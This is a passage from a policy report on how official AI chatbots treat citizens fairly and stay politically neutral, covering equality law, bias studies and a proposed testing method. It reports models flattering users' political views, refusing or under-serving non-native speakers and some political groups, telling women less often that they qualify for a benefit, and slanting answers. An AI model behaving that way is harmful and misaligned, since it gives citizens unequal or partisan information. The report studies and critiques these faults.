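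The Act requires departments to have regard to equality but does not require equal results. A department that tested its chatbot on people with limited English, found weaker answers and weighed the cost of improving them might comply even if a gap remained. A department that never checked for a gap would be more likely to breach the duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it because the force had never checked whether its facial recognition software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

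Complying with the duty may also involve treating some people more favourably than others (subsection (6)), and authorities must take account of disabled people's disabilities. The Department for Education's *Equality Act 2010 and the Public Sector Equality Duty*, a page in its standards for digital services, links the duty to making services accessible and inclusive.

In America, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds federal agencies, and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in the programmes they run. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many run by states. The First Amendment generally stops officials from penalising people for their political views, so someone who got worse answers because of their party might have a clearer legal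 argument in America than in Britain.

### Two people ask about the same benefit

Suppose someone writes to an official chatbot, "I look after my mother for 40 hours a week. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" Another person sends the same message and adds, "I've voted Labour all my life." Voting history doesn't affect eligibility, so both need to know that the benefit requires at least 35 hours of care a week, that the mother must receive a qualifying disability benefit, and that there is a limit on the carer's earnings.

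If the second person had added "We live in Glasgow", the answer should have changed, because Scotland has replaced Carer's Allowance with its own payment. If they had written in hesitant English, the chatbot could have used shorter sentences, as long as it kept all the conditions. An identical answer would have served them badly in either case. A reasonable rule is that the chatbot may use a fact about someone if the rules of the benefit depend on it, or if it affects how well the person can use the answer.

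Favouritism could be hard to spot in a single reply. A chatbot might tell a Labour voter about the government's record on carers, or leave a related benefit out of its answer to someone it classed as an opponent of welfare. Each reply could be accurate, and neither person would see the other's.

Politics is occasionally relevant to an answer. For example, someone who asks about working at a polling station needs to know that people employed on a candidate's campaign cannot do so. This rule depends on what the person has done, so the chatbot can ask about campaign work without guessing how they vote.

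It should be just as reluctant to guess where people live. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested models on nine varieties of English and found that they tended to label Scottish, Irish and Indian English as British, and Canadian English as American. A model that relied on such guesses could easily send the carer in Glasgow to the wrong benefit. Asking where they live would avoid the mistake.

### When a user's politics changes the answer

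Experiments suggest that models do not reliably follow this rule. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind GOV.UK Chat's first prototype. They had it write short biographies of different kinds of people, began each conversation with one of these biographies, and then made requests that the model sometimes refused.

The model refused 44% of right-leaning political requests, such as how to dismantle public healthcare, when they came from conservatives and 76% when they came from liberals. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles on every kind of request, and it tended to treat supporters of teams with conservative fans more like users who said they were conservative (a correlation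 of 0.42).

The biographies were stereotypes, and few people write five sentences about themselves before asking a question. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. But later research using more natural conversations has found related behaviour in much newer models.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns before asking a question such as whether abortion should be legal. Timoneda assigned those views at random, so if answers differed between groups of users by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the users had revealed.

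GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users (48 of 139) and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers.

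Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, which is roughly what a civil servant should do. By that standard, Gemma behaved best, and Claude's fault was to make exceptions for one group. GOV.UK Chat uses a version of Claude, but with government instructions and documents that Timoneda did not test, so these figures do not show how it behaves. The results are more reassuring on settled questions, which are closer than abortion is to most of what people ask a government service. Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking.

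People can reveal their politics by naming a group they belong to or by arguing for a view. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used 450 policy dilemmas to test the two separately in 13 models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A model that shifted a lot in response to opinions did not necessarily shift in response to labels, so a tester who tried only "I'm a conservative" could miss sycophancy toward opinions.

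Fu and colleagues also used the system prompt to give some models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing political character. This changed the models' starting position but had little effect on how far they then shifted towards the user. An instruction to behave like a civil servant might work better, but officials should test it before relying on it.

Changing the model's internal calculations may be a more direct remedy. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) located a pattern representing partisan identity in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Removing or strengthening the pattern changed the model's output predictably. A department that rents a closed model cannot do this itself, but it could use software to delete irrelevant political remarks before the model reads the question. The software would delete the carer's voting history but keep the reference to Glasgow. It would also need testing, because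 it would sometimes delete relevant details, as with the campaign worker.

### Fluency, dialect and sex

Differences in how people write probably affect more users of a government service than differences in politics do. In Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara's *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), an early Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, against 3.6% when given no information about the user. It told one of these speakers that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama 3 had no comparable gap in refusals, although their accuracy also fell for some of these users.

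Outright refusals may now be a smaller problem. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and found refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for the newer GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in Swahili and Zulu. These figures count only replies with no substantive information, so they leave out answers in Zulu that were poor but had some substance.

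The quality of answers still varies with the fluency of the request. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models. For each extra point the English received on one of several four-point scales, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so at the upper estimate, two points of fluency made more difference than a tenfold increase in size.

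Poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies, though spelling mistakes did not generally carry over. All the tasks involved writing, such as drafting or summarising, and a question about a benefit leaves less room for this kind of imitation. One of the scales also measured how fully the request was developed, and a human clerk will also give a worse answer to a vague question. The clerk would usually ask what the person meant, which GOV.UK Chat can now do.

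Dialect has affected models' accuracy on plain factual questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 to 20 on another. Some of that fall would have happened on any second attempt, because some of the first correct answers were lucky guesses. But lucky guesses don't explain why average accuracy was also lower across all the questions, including those first answered incorrectly.

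*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a benefits office. The researchers added the same factual questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, sex and ethnicity were known. Some of the questions asked whether the user qualified for an American benefit, and included all the relevant facts.

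Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although the rules did not depend on sex. The average effect was small, perhaps a percentage point or two in the chance of a "yes". But if a service answered this question for 100,000 women, a one-point difference would mean 1,000 fewer were told they qualified. Kearney and colleagues did not establish which features of the conversations caused the difference, and some users may have stated their sex.

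### What 22,000 questions can show

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Open Data Institute and its partners built a British test of questions about government services. They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers, each for an imagined person with a given age, education, income, region and level of digital skill. Seven models then answered 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500.

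Another model split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that the expected answer supports, and recall, the number of supported claims relative to the number of expected facts. A reply with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 60%. If the expected answer contains 15 facts, recall is 80% and the score is 0.69.

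Without examples to follow, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87, and Kimi K2 the lowest, 0.75. Most models had a median above 0.9, so a minority of bad answers pulled their averages down. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions. Claude made about 17 more claims per reply than the expected answers, and could have scored 0.87 only if the checking model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted many of the extra claims. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and may have been too lenient.

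The Open Data Institute highlighted one mistake in which a model failed to adapt its answer to where the user lived. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman in Scotland that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available there, but it is available in England and not in Scotland.

The published results do not compare the imagined people, so they cannot show whether a pensioner with few digital skills got worse answers than a graduate. Even a breakdown by person would be hard to interpret, because different people asked different questions. A test of equal treatment has to have different people ask the same question.

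### A six-point gap

In a hypothetical paired-prompt test, a tester writes 1,000 questions about benefits twice, once in fluent English and once in the English of an intermediate learner, with the same facts in both. The chatbot refuses to answer 12% of the fluent versions and 18% of the learner versions.

| Hypothetical test | Questions | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
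| Learner's English | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Difference | | 60 | 6 points |

If we treat the two groups as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82/1,000), or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval is roughly 3 to 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparing the two versions of each question can give a more precise estimate. If the chatbot refused 100 questions in both versions, 20 only in fluent English and 80 only in learner's English, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 8 points. But if the tester had instead asked 50 questions 20 times each, both intervals would be too narrow, because repeating a question adds little information about how the chatbot handles others.

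The test would show that this version of the chatbot refused more often when the English was weaker. That could be the starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination, which means applying the same practice to everyone in a way that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Fluency is not a protected characteristic, but race is, and it includes nationality and national origins. People born abroad are more likely to write like the learner.

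The claimant would have to show that the result applies to real people, since a tester's imitation of learner's English may differ from what migrants write. The claimant would also have to show that they were personally disadvantaged by the practice. The department could try to justify the practice, for example by showing that the refusals prevented dangerous misunderstandings and that no gentler method worked, but this would be hard to argue for ordinary benefit questions. If the facts were strong enough for a court to infer discrimination, the department would have to disprove it.

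The result could matter sooner under section 149. Officials who saw a six-point gap and released the chatbot without considering that gap would struggle to show due regard. A gap of one point or none would make due regard easier to show, but it would not prove that accepted questions got equally good answers.

If the two groups had been supporters of different parties, a British claimant with the same figures would probably have no case under the Equality Act. The figures would still be good evidence of a breach of general impartiality, and a reason to correct the chatbot.

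### Luck as a form of unequal treatment

Two people who type identical words can get different answers, as users of America.gov did. Discrimination law offers little help to the person who gets the worse answer, since nobody treated them worse because of who they are. Civil servants would still consider it a failure if two clerks in the same office gave opposite answers about the same pension.

A lottery can be a fair way to share out something scarce, such as places at a popular school. Correct information about a pension is not scarce, so nothing justifies handing it out by chance. When errors are random rather than systematic, a person may get the right answer by asking again, but someone who has just received a confident wrong answer has no reason to do so.

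*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which used questions from Swiss referendums, found that added context made Gemini refuse less often and Grok refuse more often. America.gov uses both models. A citizen who explained why they were asking might be more likely to get an answer from Gemini but less likely to get one from Grok, and would not know which model would reply.

Testers have to measure how much answers vary within a group before they compare groups. Li and colleagues found that two sets of biographies describing the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for restricted information. If a tester had labelled one set "Black" and the other "white", the gap would have looked like racial bias. Asking each question ten times and writing several versions of each imagined person would reduce the risk of this mistake.

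Officials can reduce variation in the chatbot's answers by storing approved answers to common questions. Everyone who asked about the 35-hour rule would then get the same text. Stored answers fit badly when people's circumstances differ, so the chatbot would still have to find out whether a carer lived in Scotland.

### People who cannot ask

Some people cannot use GOV.UK Chat. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* reports that it supports only English and works only in the government's phone app, which needs iOS 16 or Android 10 or later. Josephine McCartney, who runs the charity The Childhood Trust, objected that not everybody has a mobile phone and that people who speak English as a second language often need extra help to claim benefits. The research group Policy in Practice estimates that about £24 billion in benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year.

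Launching a chatbot in an app is not unfair in itself. People without the app can still read the guidance online or ring a helpline, and they are no worse off when somebody else gets a quicker answer. That would change if a department cut its helpline because the chatbot had reduced the number of calls, since the remaining callers would include many of the people least able to switch to the chatbot.

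Disabled people have a stronger legal claim, because British service providers must make reasonable adjustments for them. An app that works with a screen reader may meet a blind user's needs, but someone with a learning disability may need to talk to a person, no matter how simply the chatbot writes.

Distrust can also be a barrier. Lizzie Cho, chief executive of the London charity Nova New Opportunities, told Big Issue that people in her community feared that someone would misuse their data and that it would affect their benefits. The government replied that users don't need to share personal information, which the system tries to block anyway. People who already distrust the government may not believe this until someone they know shows them how the app works.

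The 88% figure for questions answered excludes all of these people, because someone who cannot open the app never asks it a question. Officials would have to look for them elsewhere, for instance by asking helpline callers whether they had tried the chatbot and what had stopped them.

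## Measuring the political leanings of models

Testers also have to check whether a chatbot favours the same political side with all users, because comparing the answers different users get will not expose this. A measured tendency of a model's answers to favour one side of politics is called a political leaning. Academics, newspapers and AI companies have published many measurements of political leaning in general-purpose models. Most show a leaning to the left, but the results differ widely on its size and on which models lean most strongly.

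### Questionnaires written for people

The simplest method is to have the model take a political quiz. The usual choice is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent picks strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

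Models usually lean left on political tests. David Rozado gave 24 of them eleven such tests in 2024, and most scored left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

Many models do not naturally answer by choosing one of the quiz's four options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the propositions to ten models without requiring them to choose. GPT-4 never picked an option, and the model that did so most often, a version of Mistral, picked one only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63% argued both sides and almost all stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The quiz cannot score such replies, although they would be appropriate from a civil servant.

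Most earlier researchers had therefore told the model it must choose. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful versions of this instruction, ending with a warning that otherwise "I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-4 still hardly ever chose. GPT-3.5 mostly did, but its score depended on the wording. It scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when asked how it "perceives" a proposition, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. The two results are about three points apart, more than the distance the website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

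The requested format also affected the answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or a similar text that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions. Two thirds of the changes that affected its economic score moved the score to the right.

Defenders of the quiz can point out that GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every multiple-choice wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly justifies using the test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The quiz's defenders and critics may both be right, since a forced-choice quiz seems fairly good at showing which way a model leans but poor at showing how strongly.

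Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried to average out the effects of format. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other settings. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average.

Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the website's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, so each counts heavily. By their formula, the economic score of a model that answered at random would have a standard deviation of about two points (a variance of 3.91). A single run could easily put such a model at −2 and lead to reports of left-wing bias. Over many runs its average would be close to zero, so it would look centrist. The smallest models did score near the centre,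 and the researchers warn against reading this as moderation.

### Parties and languages outside the United States

A Dutch or Danish voter would rather know which parties a model resembles than that it scores −3 on the Political Compass, which means little to them. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They cut each motion down to its proposed action, because the preamble often argues for that action, and told the models to answer only "for" or "against" (or, in Spain, "abstain"). They could then compare the models' votes with the parties' votes.

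In all three countries the models agreed more with left-wing and centrist parties than with conservative ones. In Spain they were closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties. The Dutch results were less clear. On economics the models scored about 4 to 6 on a 0-to-10 scale, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left because of the parties in that range, although 5 is the midpoint. On social questions the same models were close to moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats, and far from the progressive parties they resembled on economics. Most of the models were small or old, and the method still forces models to choose an answer.

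In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark tested newer models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, on statements from questionnaires that match Danish voters with candidates. The models' answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The models also recommended some parties far too often, as in the Dutch data protection authority's test.

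The language of the question can also change the result. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a 2025 study by Yuksel and others in which models' political orientation shifted significantly with the language of the query. Debevc and colleagues also found differences between languages, but attribute them to drift in the scores rather than to the model adopting each country's outlook. A government that uses a model to answer the public in two languages would need to test it in both.

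### Open answers and who scores them

People rarely ask a chatbot to tick a box, so many newer tests let the model write an answer and then score the text. In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). One question concerned *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. OpenAI's model wrote that the decision should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's gave opposing views.

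GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that most people do not use its products this way.

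*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique published online, replicated the main results for two of the models, then relaxed the Post's conditions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
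| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so a model answering no is little evidence of left-wing bias. The instructions had a larger effect than these questions. One instruction told the model not to give "the essay" a title. According to the critique, the word "essay" may have prompted one-sided arguments, although this effect was within the margin of error.

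Mentioning both sides is a weak standard of neutrality, because a model can mention both and still recommend the same side every time. The critique therefore had newer models rescore the answers to the remaining questions more strictly. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. So the Post's method exaggerated how often these models leave out right-wing arguments, but the Post was right that they lean left.

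AI companies also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (best) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

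The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Calm questions produced little bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

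Using a model as the grader makes large tests affordable, but the grader may have a political leaning too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently classified neutral articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that mistakes neutral text for left-wing text would find a left-wing bias in a balanced chatbot.

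### Slant as voters see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of models' answers. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

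*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) contrasts two models' answers to one of the questions, whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

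On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain of left-wing bias. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 did best, with no perceived slant on 21 topics, a left-wing slant on six and a right-wing slant on three.

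The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Respondents then saw less bias and were more likely to trust the answers, so part of the leaning seems easy to remove.

Perceived slant is a poor guide to accuracy, as Hall accepts. If most drivers believed that the fuel tax had raised prices by twice as much as it had, they would see a correct answer as government propaganda. But perceptions matter more for an official chatbot than for a commercial one, because people who voted against the government also have to trust it. This method measures something close to that trust.

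### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test of political leaning, the tester asks a model to do the same task for two opposed sides and compares the answers. The tester might request one essay on why the fuel tax helps the country and another on why it harms it. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs in favour and a few bullet points against would be favouring the tax, even though it had completed both tasks.

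Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts asked for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46% of answers, and Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

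Anthropic ran this test on its own models and its competitors', using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The agreement between models is somewhat reassuring, but two graders that learned from similar text could also make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude put more weight than GPT-5 did on whether the two answers were equally substantial and well presented.

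A model can score well on this test by writing good essays for either side on request, and still favor one side when somebody asks which policy is better. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a second round of the perception study, on models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, a few months before Anthropic gave Grok 4 its score of 96%.

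### Conflicting results for current models

The evaluation firm Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. A model played the user, and a panel of four models judged the results. Vetto's results for four current models look very different from the Post's.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Neutrality tests passed (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
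| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test but the worst of the five that Vetto compared. The Post scored a single short answer, while Vetto simulated adversarial users who continued the conversation. Gemini may give both sides at first but fail to keep doing so when a user persists. America.gov uses Gemini and Grok, so an American official who saw only one of these comparisons could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which of the two to worry about.

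Grok is particularly hard to place. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because some evaluations found that Grok leans left, like most models, and another found that it was the only one of eight models to lean right. It has also changed over time. The New York Times repeatedly gave it questions from an ideology survey. By July 2025, updates from its developer, xAI, had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

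Developers' own reports cover political leaning unevenly. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has sections on coding, biology and sycophancy but none on political leaning.

### Three places to put zero

All these tests need a baseline, the answer that counts as unbiased. There are at least three possible baselines, and whether a given answer counts as biased can depend on which one is used.

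Suppose ministers say the fuel tax will cut traffic by 10%, and the opposition says it will not cut traffic at all. The median estimate among voters is a 2% cut, and the best studies suggest 8%. A driver asks the chatbot, which answers "about 5%".

| Baseline | Unbiased answer | Verdict on "about 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | 5% | Neutral |
| Median voter | 2% | Slanted towards the government |
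| Evidence | 8% | Slanted towards the opposition |

The midpoint is the easiest baseline to calculate, but politicians can move it. If the opposition claimed that the tax would increase traffic by 10%, the midpoint would fall to zero without any new evidence. The median voter is harder for one party to move and has some democratic appeal, but voters can be badly wrong about facts. On a factual question, an official chatbot should therefore use the evidence.

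Several published results depend on this choice. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* points out that ample evidence shows tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it. A model that repeats this evidence now scores as left-leaning because the party has changed its position. The opposite mistake is to balance everything. In 2024 Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and Google quickly corrected it.

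Models may appear to lean left partly because they follow the evidence. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes research suggesting that leading models may be converging on a shared, evidence-based way of judging contentious claims. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the test questions are about values. For example, no study can show that the death penalty is wrong, and a majority of Americans have supported it for decades.

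An official chatbot should not endorse any position on questions of value, so it does not need to find the right point between left and right. The natural baseline is an answer that contains no judgement in the chatbot's own voice. Testers can then treat both "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" as errors, and count them separately to see whether one is more common.

### Whether a slanted answer changes minds

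A model's political leaning does more harm if it changes people's opinions. Experimenters can measure this by randomly assigning people to read slanted or balanced answers and comparing how much their views change. Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that recent research suggested models' output could shape attitudes to policy, but that it was not yet clear whether the effect was larger or smaller than that of other media. He thinks people may be more susceptible to a chatbot than to a broadcaster because they treat the chatbot as an adviser, whereas a broadcaster is plainly addressing everybody.

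The total effect of a slanted answer depends on how many people read it as well as how persuasive it is. If a slanted answer changed the mind of one reader in 200, and 100,000 drivers asked an official chatbot about the fuel tax, 500 of them would change their view. Those 500 people, spread across a country, would rarely decide an election.

Evidence that a model's political leaning persuades people would make it more urgent to fix, but the leaning would still be a problem if it persuaded few, because officials' duty to be impartial does not depend on how many people they persuade.

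### What these scores mean for an official chatbot

Researchers, journalists and companies ran these tests on general-purpose models and consumer chatbots, not on a government's own service. An official chatbot may use the same model, but its instructions, the documents it draws on and the questions it refuses to answer can strengthen or weaken the model's political leaning.

Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer service, which includes instructions to be even-handed about politics. GOV.UK Chat uses the government's prompt instead, and Anthropic does not require organisations that build on its models to follow its even-handedness standards. The 94% and 95% scores therefore do not carry over to GOV.UK Chat, which might do better or worse with the government's prompt.

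Officials also control the length of answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* criticises the Post for demanding 30 words of simple English, because almost no real user does that. But a government service might make such a demand. GOV.UK Chat's prompt asks for GOV.UK's style, which favours short, plain text, and people read its answers on a phone. If short answers leave less room for the other side of an argument, an official chatbot could show a stronger leaning than the same model does elsewhere.

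The effect of retrieval is harder to predict. A model that retrieves plain guidance has little opportunity to favour anyone, but a left-leaning model that retrieves a ministerial press release might end up arguing for a right-wing government. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and choose the sources. Forum AI did consider sources when it asked four consumer chatbots more than 3,100 questions. It found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Because this figure combines three faults, it does not show how much bias came from the sources.

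Refusals are a further problem because the companies' tests reward behaviour that would be wrong for an official. Suppose one person asks GOV.UK Chat to make the case for the fuel tax and another asks for the case against. A British official would give the supporter the government's published reasons and tell the critic that officials do not argue against government policy. Anthropic's test would presumably mark this pair as uneven, and OpenAI's might treat the reply to the critic as an unjustified refusal. A chatbot that wrote a persuasive essay for each person would score better on both tests, although officials are not allowed to do this.

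Published scores still help officials decide which answers to test first. If voters perceive a model as slanted on taxation, officials who plan to use it for tax enquiries should start with its answers about tax.

### A test for an official chatbot

Officials should test the whole service as the public will use it, with its own prompt, documents and guardrails. They could take ordinary questions from stored conversations, after removing personal details, and add questions that people on opposite sides might ask. One driver might ask, "Why should I pay more to get to work?" and another, "Why is the tax so low when the air is so dirty?" Some tests should continue for 20 or 30 messages, since Vetto's results suggest that answers may start out balanced but no longer be so by the tenth.

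For each answer, raters would record whether the chatbot:

- stated a contested judgement in its own voice
- left out a relevant published fact
- promoted a policy when nobody had asked about its merits
- refused without giving a true reason

The raters should include supporters of different parties and should not know which version of the chatbot wrote each answer. People who know the relevant policy should check the facts. A model could do most of the grading if it came from a different developer than the chatbot's model and agreed with the human raters on a sample. Officials should not expect perfect agreement, because Anthropic's human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

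To find the cause of a slant, officials could reuse the successor test's mock guidance on the charge per mile, matching it to the real fuel-tax guidance in style and length. Suppose raters found an unattributed judgement in favour of the policy in 48 of 400 answers about the fuel tax (12%) and in 16 of 400 about the charge per mile (4%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12 points if the questions are all different. A chatbot that simply favoured the policies of whoever was in power would have produced similar rates for both, so this result would suggest a leaning towards the fuel tax.

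Equal rates of 12% would indicate a different fault, that the chatbot was endorsing whatever its documents favoured. Officials could then try instructing it more clearly to attribute judgements to the government. If the rates differed, they could repeat the test with another developer's model. If the gap disappeared, the original model was probably the cause. If it remained, the cause was more likely to be the prompt, the documents or the way staff had written the mock guidance.

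With five raters for each of the 800 answers, the main comparison would need 4,000 ratings, about 2% of the number that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected. A government could afford to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model. Grok's political leaning shifted within a few months in 2025, which is a good reason to do so.

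## Neutrality as a condition of purchase and as a developer's rule

Officials who find a political leaning in a finished chatbot can rewrite its instructions or try another developer's model. The US government also tries to address the problem earlier by making neutrality a condition of purchase. Developers have their own neutrality rules, but neither these nor the government's condition requires quite the same impartiality that a civil servant practices.

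### The order and the memo

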